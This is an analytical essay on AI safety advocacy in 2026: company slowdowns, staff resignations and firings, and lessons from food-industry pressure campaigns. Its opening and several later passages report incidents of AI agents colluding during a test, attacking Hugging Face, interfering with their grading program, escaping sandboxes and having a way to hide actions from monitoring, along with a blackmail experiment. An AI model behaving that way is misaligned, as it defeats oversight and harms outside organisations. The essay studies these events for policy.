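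Within seven months Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down. In July, employees of frontier developers had published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". That same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test had found a way to communicate. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some gave up their own chances in the test to help the group.

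OpenAI then paused training twice. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had halted frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

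Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between the two incidents. He wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, and asked for independent evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours.

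### Persuasion or incidents?

OpenAI's pauses look like responses to incidents. Advocates had asked for a slowdown for years without getting one, and each pause came within weeks of a security failure. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their environments, and it restarted training on 1 October, once it had fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. If OpenAI had accepted the case for going slower, it would have had a reason to wait longer.

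Amodei's change of mind is harder to explain. His own account attributes it to events. According to La Tercera, he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too limited for researchers to study deception or loss of control in them. He said his view had changed because AI was now helping to build its successors and because the agents had attacked Hugging Face. His earlier statements fit this account. In June, he had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved far too slowly for AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that the June essay supported government power to intervene when risky systems are deployed, while the September one went further, asking for a slower pace overall.

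But an executive may prefer to say that a rival's accident moved him, rather than pressure from his own staff. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that Amodei's essay appeared days after Anthropic researchers, one of whom was resigning, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The employees' letter had already used the phrase that became the essay's title. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the need to pace the frontier for weeks, though those weeks also followed the attack.

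The order of events in February and September is better evidence than anyone's stated reasons. In February the advocates already had the same arguments as in September, many of the same friends inside Anthropic and easy access to its chief executive, but the company weakened its pledge. By September there had also been a serious incident, and the chief executive called for a slowdown. This suggests that persuasion was not enough without the incident. To show that persuasion contributed anything, we would want drafts or internal discussions from before 11 July, when the attack began, or a comparison with a similar incident in an industry where nobody had prepared a response.

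A company that had never heard of misaligned AI might have treated the attack as an ordinary security breach, patched the hole and said as little as possible. Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from an investigation METR published in August, which described how the agents had cooperated and tried to interfere with the program grading them. Advocates had also spent years giving people a way to understand such behaviour. Simon Willison (2026) relays what a member of Anthropic's alignment team told a journalist about one of its best-known experiments, in which models in a fictional company resorted to blackmail. The team member said the aim was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results vivid enough to make the risk feel real to people who had never considered it.

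This is close to what Milton Friedman said about crises. The incident created demand for a response, and the safety community had a proposal ready and an organisation able to carry it out. Anthropic may also have had commercial motives, though these already existed in February. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and limits agreed among the leading companies could make it harder for newcomers to compete.

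### What the companies have conceded so far

The most concrete result is access for independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to that of employees and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, have already found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

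NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and companies, a lack of uniform rules, and tests that often cannot predict how a model will behave outside them. It is also unclear who should pay for evaluations. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If the two employees are right, evaluators may learn less from a company's staff than the new arrangements suggest.

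The companies have conceded much less on speed. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable.

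In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scornful of how little Anthropic would slow down. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when one ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, whereas Amodei had hoped for a year or two. Even 84 days overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

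Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a small first step, and a company acting alone has reason to start small. Still, a sympathetic chief executive offered only this after a serious incident, public warnings from his own researchers and endorsements from his main rivals.

### Quiet and blunt persuasion

Advocates disagree about how openly to speak to governments. One of the founders of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, estimates that 70% of its work is out of public view, such as private memos and letters to a single official. He used to arrive at meetings with an urgent speech prepared. Now he tries to find out what the official is working on that month, sends a useful note about it, and waits until somebody asks about the dangers that worry him most. CeSIA used this approach to add questions about whistleblowers and risk thresholds to an international form on which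 AI companies report their safety practices.

This is permeation in the Fabian style, and it has the same weaknesses. An adviser who is always useful may never say anything unwelcome. Outsiders can't criticise bad private advice because they don't see it. Advisers can also lose their access at the next election. CeSIA's founder admits most of this, and accepts that louder campaigners may have helped quieter ones gain some of their access.

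In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues for bluntness. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares thinks that people who hide their real fear make listeners suspicious, and that those who treat it as shameful teach others to see it that way.

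His main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky in 2025. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But famous people they didn't know mostly ignored their emails, and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private but would not do so in public, much like the volunteers in Moscovici's experiments who changed their minds without admitting it.

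Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill failed because it never mentioned extinction plainly, so politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. In 2025 California did pass a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That supports the friend's view of what a legislature will accept, though such a law would do little about the risk of extinction that concerns Soares.

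ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, has tried blunt persuasion on a larger scale. It briefs members of the British Parliament individually, telling them that AI could cause human extinction and asking them to say so in public. It had briefed more than 140 by the time it last described the campaign in detail, and by the end of 2025 more than 100 had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. That is a respectable minority of the roughly 1,450 members of both houses, won in little more than a year. The campaign shows that frank talk about extinction does not drive all politicians away, but Britain still had no law imposing such rules in the autumn of 2026.

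The choice between the two styles depends partly on who has the power to act. In France, a handful of presidential and ministerial advisers settle most AI policy, and a campaigner who annoys one of them may lose them all. A British campaigner can approach hundreds of legislators, so one bad meeting does little harm. The quiet approach can also use public opinion. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which French supporters of firm limits on AI outnumbered opponents by nine to one. It shows officials the result to assure them that they can act without political risk.

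## What have resignation and refusal achieved at AI companies?

Unlike advocates who write memos to ministers, employees of AI companies can withhold their work. Since 2018 some have refused particular work or resigned, hoping to change what their company does or to warn people outside it. They have won a great deal of publicity and a few clear concessions, most of which were easy for their companies to make.

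### Google and the Pentagon

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the work. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that in June Google announced it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that ruled out building weapons, and that in October it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

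Belfield gives much of the credit to the employees' bargaining power. Companies were competing for a small supply of AI researchers, and he quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind telling researchers to "vote with their feet". But Google gave up little by making the concession, since Maven was a tiny part of its business. Google also lacked some of the government certifications required for the cloud contract, which gave it a second reason to drop that bid. The refusal did not stop Maven, which Palantir and other contractors carried on.

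Google later reversed its position. In 2022 it won a share of the contract that replaced the one it had declined to bid for, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Hassabis and another executive explained the change, writing that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

Some of Google's staff protested again in 2026, this time over a new Pentagon deal. Alex Turner, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, objected because he thought the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he won more than 250 employees' support for a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. Neither got him the limits he wanted, and he announced his resignation in July. Google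 says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner says nothing binds the company to that position.

Any of three changes since 2018 could explain why the tactic failed the second time. The petition was much smaller, rivals were competing for military work, and Google had dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

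### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Between February and May 2024, eight people known for their concern about safety left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Jan Leike, who co-led the team studying how to control superintelligence, resigned and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly when AI reached human level.

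Not all of them chose to leave. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what information. *OpenAI 8*, a commentary from that June, discusses Aschenbrenner's account, in which the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment.

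There is little sign that the resignations made OpenAI more careful. OpenAI closed Leike's team within days. Five months earlier, ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff, had contributed to a post announcing the team's research grants. Transformer found that only three of them still worked at OpenAI. In July OpenAI moved the head of its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, to other work. His successor left the role in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI then divided the team's work among several groups and put one committee in charge of safety governance, which may be a good arrangement but is not one that the people who left had asked for.

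Some of those who left OpenAI went on to help other companies build frontier AI. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left that August, joined Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever started his own company to build superintelligence.

OpenAI changed how it treated people who resigned. It had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them. Within a week OpenAI said it would not take anyone's earned shares and would release most former employees from their promise. It probably acted so quickly because the terms were hard to defend in public and easy to drop.

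### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to allow criticism about risk and to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

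No frontier developer adopted the whole list, but California's SB 53 made part of it law. Large developers must now provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and they may not retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law mainly protects people whose job is to manage such dangers, and it doesn't cover someone who goes to a newspaper. Other groups had also campaigned for protection, so the letter deserves only some of the credit.

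### The resignations of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in mid-February that several safety researchers at the leading companies had publicly quit within a week. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, said the world was in peril. A researcher at OpenAI quit because she thought advertising in ChatGPT created "a potential for manipulating users", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The press covered the resignations widely. Later that month, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause.

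Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention when he left Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left Anthropic after four months, before he owned any of its shares, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate how powerful its technology was. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what it would do as the race intensified.

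Earlier critics had mostly spoken alone, but two senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, treats their support as the main thing that was new about the case.

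*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post. Whether he changed what any company did is less clear. Within a week, Dario Amodei called for slower development in a long essay, but he was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face, and Nolan attributes the companies' pauses partly to July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Given the essay's length, Amodei had probably begun it before Coxon resigned, so the resignation may have affected its timing more than its content.

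Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, but so far no company has gone beyond pauses of a few weeks. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned soon afterwards and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

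### The case for refusing

Holly Elmore, who campaigns with PauseAI for a pause in AI development, thinks people who fear AI should not work at AI companies at all. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, argues that one worried person cannot change a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. "The influence goes entirely the other way", she wrote. She once supported putting safety researchers into OpenAI, when it was small and still forming its culture, but changed her mind after ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and a race to win.

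One reader of her post pointed out that almost everyone believes they influence other people more than other people influence them, which cannot be true on average. But Elmore gave no data, and some later events are evidence against her claim. Coxon spent three years at two of these companies and left alarmed. If Marks is right that senior staff worry most, a long career at an AI company doesn't generally make people forget the danger.

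Her claim that silence is the greatest harm holds up better. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and other people stay quiet because they hope a company will hire them one day or don't want to offend friends who work there. People in these positions can remain as worried about AI as before and still do nothing about it. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind has described feeling vaguely afraid to talk publicly while working there, though in retrospect there was often nothing definite to fear.

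When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was going to Anthropic, Elmore replied "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*. She eventually left the effective altruists' online forum, saying it was hypocritical to try to change that community from within while telling others that they could not change AI companies that way.

Others take the warning seriously but look for precautions. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey says he promised himself and several people close to him that if he joined a frontier developer's safety team, he would donate any pay above what he could earn elsewhere. This would protect him from being swayed by the money, though he might still hesitate to give up his colleagues or his access. A reader of Elmore's post suggested keeping enough friendships outside the company to make leaving easier.

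Michael Dickens has argued for refusal by a whole company. He wants a frontier developer to shut down and announce that it does not know how to make its technology safe and will not be responsible for killing everyone. Companies often say that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same thing. Dickens replies that governments could hardly ignore a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars closing itself over safety, and that rivals who say they would like to slow down would see that at least one company was willing to stop. He admits that a shutdown would probably not produce good regulation by itself, but thinks it has better prospects than racing ahead while doing some safety research. His alternative is for the company to stop building new models and spend its remaining money on safety research and coordination.

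The strongest part of the argument concerns sincerity. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe but keeps selling the product gives listeners a reason to doubt the warning, and closing the company would remove that reason. But one reader objected that this would work only for OpenAI or Anthropic, because if a less successful company closed, people would assume it was losing money and wanted an excuse.

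Rivals could also take on the engineers, chips and customers of a company that shut down, much as Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023. The signal from the shutdown would therefore have to slow other companies more than these resources sped them up. No frontier developer has tried shutting down to send such a signal. Anthropic's planned share sale, which could value the company at nearly $2 trillion according to Nolan, would make closing even harder by bringing in new shareholders.

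### The case for staying

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, replied to Elmore that her advice was overstated and probably harmful if people took it literally. Her claim that employees inevitably become corrupt did not match his experience. He had found the pressure to keep quiet worse for people who wanted jobs in AI policy than for people who dealt with the companies. He thought her argument showed, at most, that some members of the movement should keep their distance from the companies.

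Cotton-Barratt also thought a job at an AI company could make someone a better critic, because they would know more and the public would take them more seriously. He gave the example of a safety paper Google DeepMind had recently published, which he believed would have had much less influence if an unaffiliated group had written it. Elmore answered that such papers were toothless, and that what mattered was whether society came to see building ever larger models as wrong. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this would happen without a scientific consensus, widespread alarm about AI's effects on everyday life, or much better ways of coordinating.

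Another reader asked Elmore whether the people who replaced worried employees might make the companies worse. She expected almost nothing to change, because she didn't think safety staff had much effect. The two sides disagree mainly about how much effect safety staff have, since worried researchers who leave give up influence only if managers were listening to them.

Commenters on another forum argued about this in 2026. One thought the average replacement would be slightly less competent and much less aware of the risks. He guessed that if people worried about AI left in large numbers, development might slow by 1% while the field's awareness of the danger fell by 10%. He thought that if people had followed this advice years ago, AI agents would have broken out about a year later than they did, at companies that had lost everyone inclined to admit it. The companies would have disclosed less,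 and regulation would have been less likely.

His opponent said this was the wrong comparison, because someone who leaves can spend the same effort fighting the company from outside. He thought Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape control, which Vice President JD Vance said he had read. But few people who leave reach an audience like that, so others who quit could have similar influence but probably won't.

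The opponent also denied that safety work inside a company is always good for safety. He pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into popular products. The first commenter accepted the example but thought that any technique that makes AI safer will probably also make it more useful, and that a researcher who refuses to contribute to useful AI will therefore contribute little to safety.

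The records of OpenAI and Anthropic don't settle whether losing safety staff makes a company less safe. OpenAI lost many of its safety staff in 2024, and Anthropic gained some of them. If safety staff prevented serious accidents, Anthropic should have done better, but by 2026 models from both companies had taken unauthorised action against real organisations during tests. The incident at OpenAI was larger, but the companies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the departures.

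METR's investigation of that incident is better evidence for staying. METR's main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company. METR might have learned less if everyone who shared its concerns had already resigned.

### Staying and saying that it should stop

Some people want safety researchers to keep their jobs and say publicly that the whole industry should stop. In 2025 someone asked them to do this in a post on LessWrong, and several employees agreed to varying degrees. One who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable wrote that a worldwide halt lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. He thought his work did some good, because he wanted Anthropic to have influence, but he counted the acceleration it caused as a harm. An OpenAI researcher said, more mildly, that he wished companies could coordinate to avoid racing.

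A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed with the request. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic. He expected public calls for one to go unnoticed or annoy the people he was trying to influence, and thought they might lead senior managers to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. He preferred to write internal memos and make the case in the company's discussion channels. He also said that employees of a large company usually need its approval to give interviews, and that anyone who embarrassed it would lose that permission.

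His main critic replied that politicians look to the companies' own researchers to judge how serious the danger is. If those researchers discuss their technical work cheerfully and never mention that they would prefer everyone to stop, listeners will conclude that things are under control. He thought even a dozen respected people speaking frankly inside one company would make it easier for others to do the same. If a company silenced someone for a mild remark of this kind, that would suggest the person had much less influence there than they hoped.

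The Google DeepMind researcher had said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees of AI companies publicly asked for every company to be shut down. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but it made a much weaker demand, asking only for the means to slow automated AI development. Hubinger and Marks described a danger when they supported Coxon, but did not call for a halt. Many employees will evidently speak out together about the risk, but far fewer have publicly asked their own industry to stop.

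In October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. Their case suggests a limit to what employees can safely do. Korbak said a manager told him, without details or anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its secrets.

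OpenAI replied that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In the same statement, it said there had been a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but gave no details. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, later reporting suggested that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation.

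Outsiders can't tell who is right, but OpenAI said it fired the three over information that passed to outsiders, as it did when it fired Aschenbrenner in 2024. An employee is probably safer giving an opinion on social media than helping an evaluator find out what went wrong, though the evaluator may find the help more useful. The three warned that their former colleagues might now be afraid to speak and, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which it had promised before the dismissals.

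### What evidence would settle the argument

To find out whether departures make companies less careful, researchers would need to know who replaced the people who left. They could ask staff, before and after a wave of resignations, how likely a catastrophe is and whether they have ever delayed a release. They would also need to compare the answers with those from similar teams that nobody had left. No frontier developer publishes such data. Transformer's count of three people out of ten shows that one group shrank, but not what its successors believed.

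Testing Elmore's claim that companies change their employees would require surveying the same people from before they were hired until after they left. Interviewing current staff would not be enough, because those who became most worried may already have gone.

There is slightly more evidence on hiring. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that objections and public resignations work because companies fear losing talent. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. This fits the idea that a reputation for caution helps a company recruit, but Anthropic was also smaller and growing fast, and its shares may have looked like a better investment. Figures on how many people turned down job offers because of safety, and how much longer or more expensive it became to fill those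 jobs, would be more useful. The companies may well have these figures but have not released them.

The best evidence of whether a protest changed policy would be documents from before and after it. Wiblin describes one case that may allow this comparison. In 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the commerce secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model. The draft would also have overridden many state laws on AI safety. After it leaked, critics attacked it, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states. By Wiblin's account, the company would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shutdown mechanisms, but apparently not stop a company from training or releasing a model. He urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting. Anyone can compare the leaked draft with the final proposal to see what Anthropic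 conceded, but only its internal records could show whether its own staff or outside critics persuaded it.

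## Is public pressure a better route than either?

Employees have leverage because their companies need their work. Companies also need customers, suppliers and permission to build things, so a movement with no allies inside a company can threaten one of those instead. Two food campaigns did this well. American animal advocates got large companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and European environmentalists got supermarkets to drop genetically modified ingredients. Both movements were willing to deal with executives but converted few of them.

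### The campaigns against caged hens

In a standard American battery cage, a hen has less floor space than a sheet of letter paper. Animal advocates had spent decades asking the public to give up animal products, but most people kept eating them. In the 2000s and 2010s, groups such as Mercy For Animals, The Humane League and the Humane Society of the United States directed more effort at companies that buy eggs in bulk.

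Campaigners usually begin by privately asking a restaurant chain or supermarket to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a certain date. If the company refuses or stops replying, they go public with undercover film from farms, mocking advertisements, protests outside its shops and a stream of messages to its executives. When the company signs, they stop, thank it and approach a competitor, which then has to explain why it can't make the same promise.

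The demand is cheap to meet. If cage-free eggs cost a restaurant 60 cents more per dozen, a breakfast sandwich with one egg costs five cents more to make. That is easier for the restaurant to accept than a year of campaigners publishing photographs of its suppliers' barns. Once its competitors have signed too, the extra cost no longer puts it at a disadvantage.

McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch its American and Canadian restaurants to cage-free eggs within ten years, and finished in the United States about two years early. By the end of 2016, more than 200 American companies had made similar pledges, including most of the largest grocers. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of campaign groups, later counted more than 2,000 pledges worldwide and reported that companies had kept roughly nine in ten of those due by 2023. That figure is the campaigners' own, and it leaves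 out many of the biggest American pledges, which were not due until 2025. Some of those companies abandoned their targets early. The grocer Kroger, for example, replaced its promise of 100% by 2025 with about 70% by 2030.

The share of American laying hens kept cage-free rose from about 12% in 2016 to about 40% in 2024, but keeping all the pledges would have required roughly two thirds. Some of the rise came from laws. Voters in Massachusetts and California approved bans on selling eggs from caged hens, and several state legislatures passed their own.

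The same groups have done worse with a more expensive demand. Since about 2017 they have asked companies to buy chicken meat from slower-growing breeds, which eat more feed and take up barns for longer. Hundreds of companies signed, but few have changed breeds, and KFC's British business said in 2024 that it would miss the 2026 deadline. The campaigners were just as skilled and the tactics were much the same, so cost probably explains most of the difference.

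### How European supermarkets dropped GM food

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops had a harder target. Monsanto was the American company behind the GM soybeans that reached Europe in 1996. It sold seed to farmers who liked it and had little reason to care what European shoppers thought, but supermarkets cared a great deal. In Britain a few chains sold most of the groceries, many of them under the chains' own names, and an unhappy customer could easily go to another shop.

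Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups therefore put pressure on shops and food brands. In 1998 the British frozen food chain Iceland said it would remove GM ingredients from its own products. Newspapers took up the subject early the next year, and in April 1999 Tesco and the British businesses of Unilever and Nestlé made similar announcements within days of one another. European governments stopped approving new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, and farmers in the European Union still grow very few. The pressure also reached North America, where Monsanto shelved its GM wheat in 2004 after farmers there worried about losing buyers in Europe and Japan.

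The sociologist Rachel Schurman, who studied the campaign, argued that the structure of the food industry did much to make the activists effective. They were also lucky in their timing. The British government had spent years telling the public that beef was safe, then admitted in March 1996 that people were probably dying from eating beef infected with mad cow disease, so the public had little trust in official assurances about GM food.

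The campaign again stopped winning where further change would have been expensive. Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soy a year to feed animals, and shops do not have to label the meat and milk from those animals. The campaign's success also does not show that it was right. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. Supermarkets had responded to their customers' fears, and would have done so whether or not those fears were justified.

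### Do radicals help or harm moderates?

Both food movements included people who broke the law. Some British activists tore up GM crops, and some animal advocates broke into farms. The **radical flank effect** is the effect, helpful or harmful, that a movement's radical wing has on support for its moderate wing. The sociologist Herbert Haines made the idea well known in the 1980s, when he found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose as more militant groups became prominent.

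Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments, published in 2022, with 2,772 participants. One experiment was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the moderate group's description the same while varying how radical the other group was in its aims and in its tactics, such as whether it destroyed property.

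In these experiments, the moderate group gained support when the other group used radical tactics. It seemed less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. This counts against an argument that many AI safety advocates find attractive, that somebody should demand a total ban so that a modest bill looks reasonable.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading about the groups, and legislators bargaining over a bill may react differently. The group that uses radical tactics may also lose support while helping another group. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that disruptive protests, such as blocking a motorway, reduced support for the movement responsible.

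Real protests have produced a small effect in the same direction. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London for several days. Researchers surveyed the same people before and after, and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, had risen from 50.3% to 52.9%, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so other events could have contributed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which helped run the survey, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the effect can also go the other way, particularly after violence, because "suddenly the movement feels tarnished".

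### What Americans think about AI

Pressure groups in the United States start with a public that already agrees with much of what they say. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The interviews took place during a month of resignations, security failures and chief executives asking for a slowdown, so the figures may fall once those events are no longer in the news.

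About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, the main reason politicians give for not slowing down. Although 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, his opponents have not benefited much, since 39% trusted neither party on the issue.

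Extinction is a weaker concern. When YouGov asked about it directly in the summer of 2025, 43% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in a survey that year by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. These results are compatible, because someone can take the danger seriously when a pollster raises it and still think much more often about their job.

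The number of people who would change their vote over AI is also easy to overestimate. NDTV's *Trump, Iran, Economy* describes two polls from the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Emerson asked voters to rate particular issues, and AI regulation ranked among the most important. Pew asked people to name their main concern in their own words. The economy came first and government ethics second, with only 9%, so at most 9% named AI.

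Data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, have influenced more voters than AI itself. More than half of voters leaving the polls called them a major factor in their choice, though other issues mattered more, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved limits on building them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, including an outright ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine.

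The article's own survey of 1,000 adults in August found 65% opposed to a data centre in their own community. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or the industry.

Data centres are the closest AI equivalent to supermarket shelves as a place where the public can apply pressure. Developers need them to train large models, and local people can often refuse permission to build them. But a company can meet most of the objections without making its models any safer, by paying for its own power, using less water or building somewhere else. If enough places refuse, the shortage of data centres might slow AI down as a side effect of local disputes over water and electricity bills.

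### PauseAI and the protests of 2026

Groups that campaign about loss of control are much smaller than these polls might suggest. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It is a network of local organisations that want a temporary pause in developing the most powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who thinks nobody should work at AI companies, leads the American branch. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, two people who wanted to take illegal direct action founded a rival group, Stop AI, in 2024. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone to court for it.

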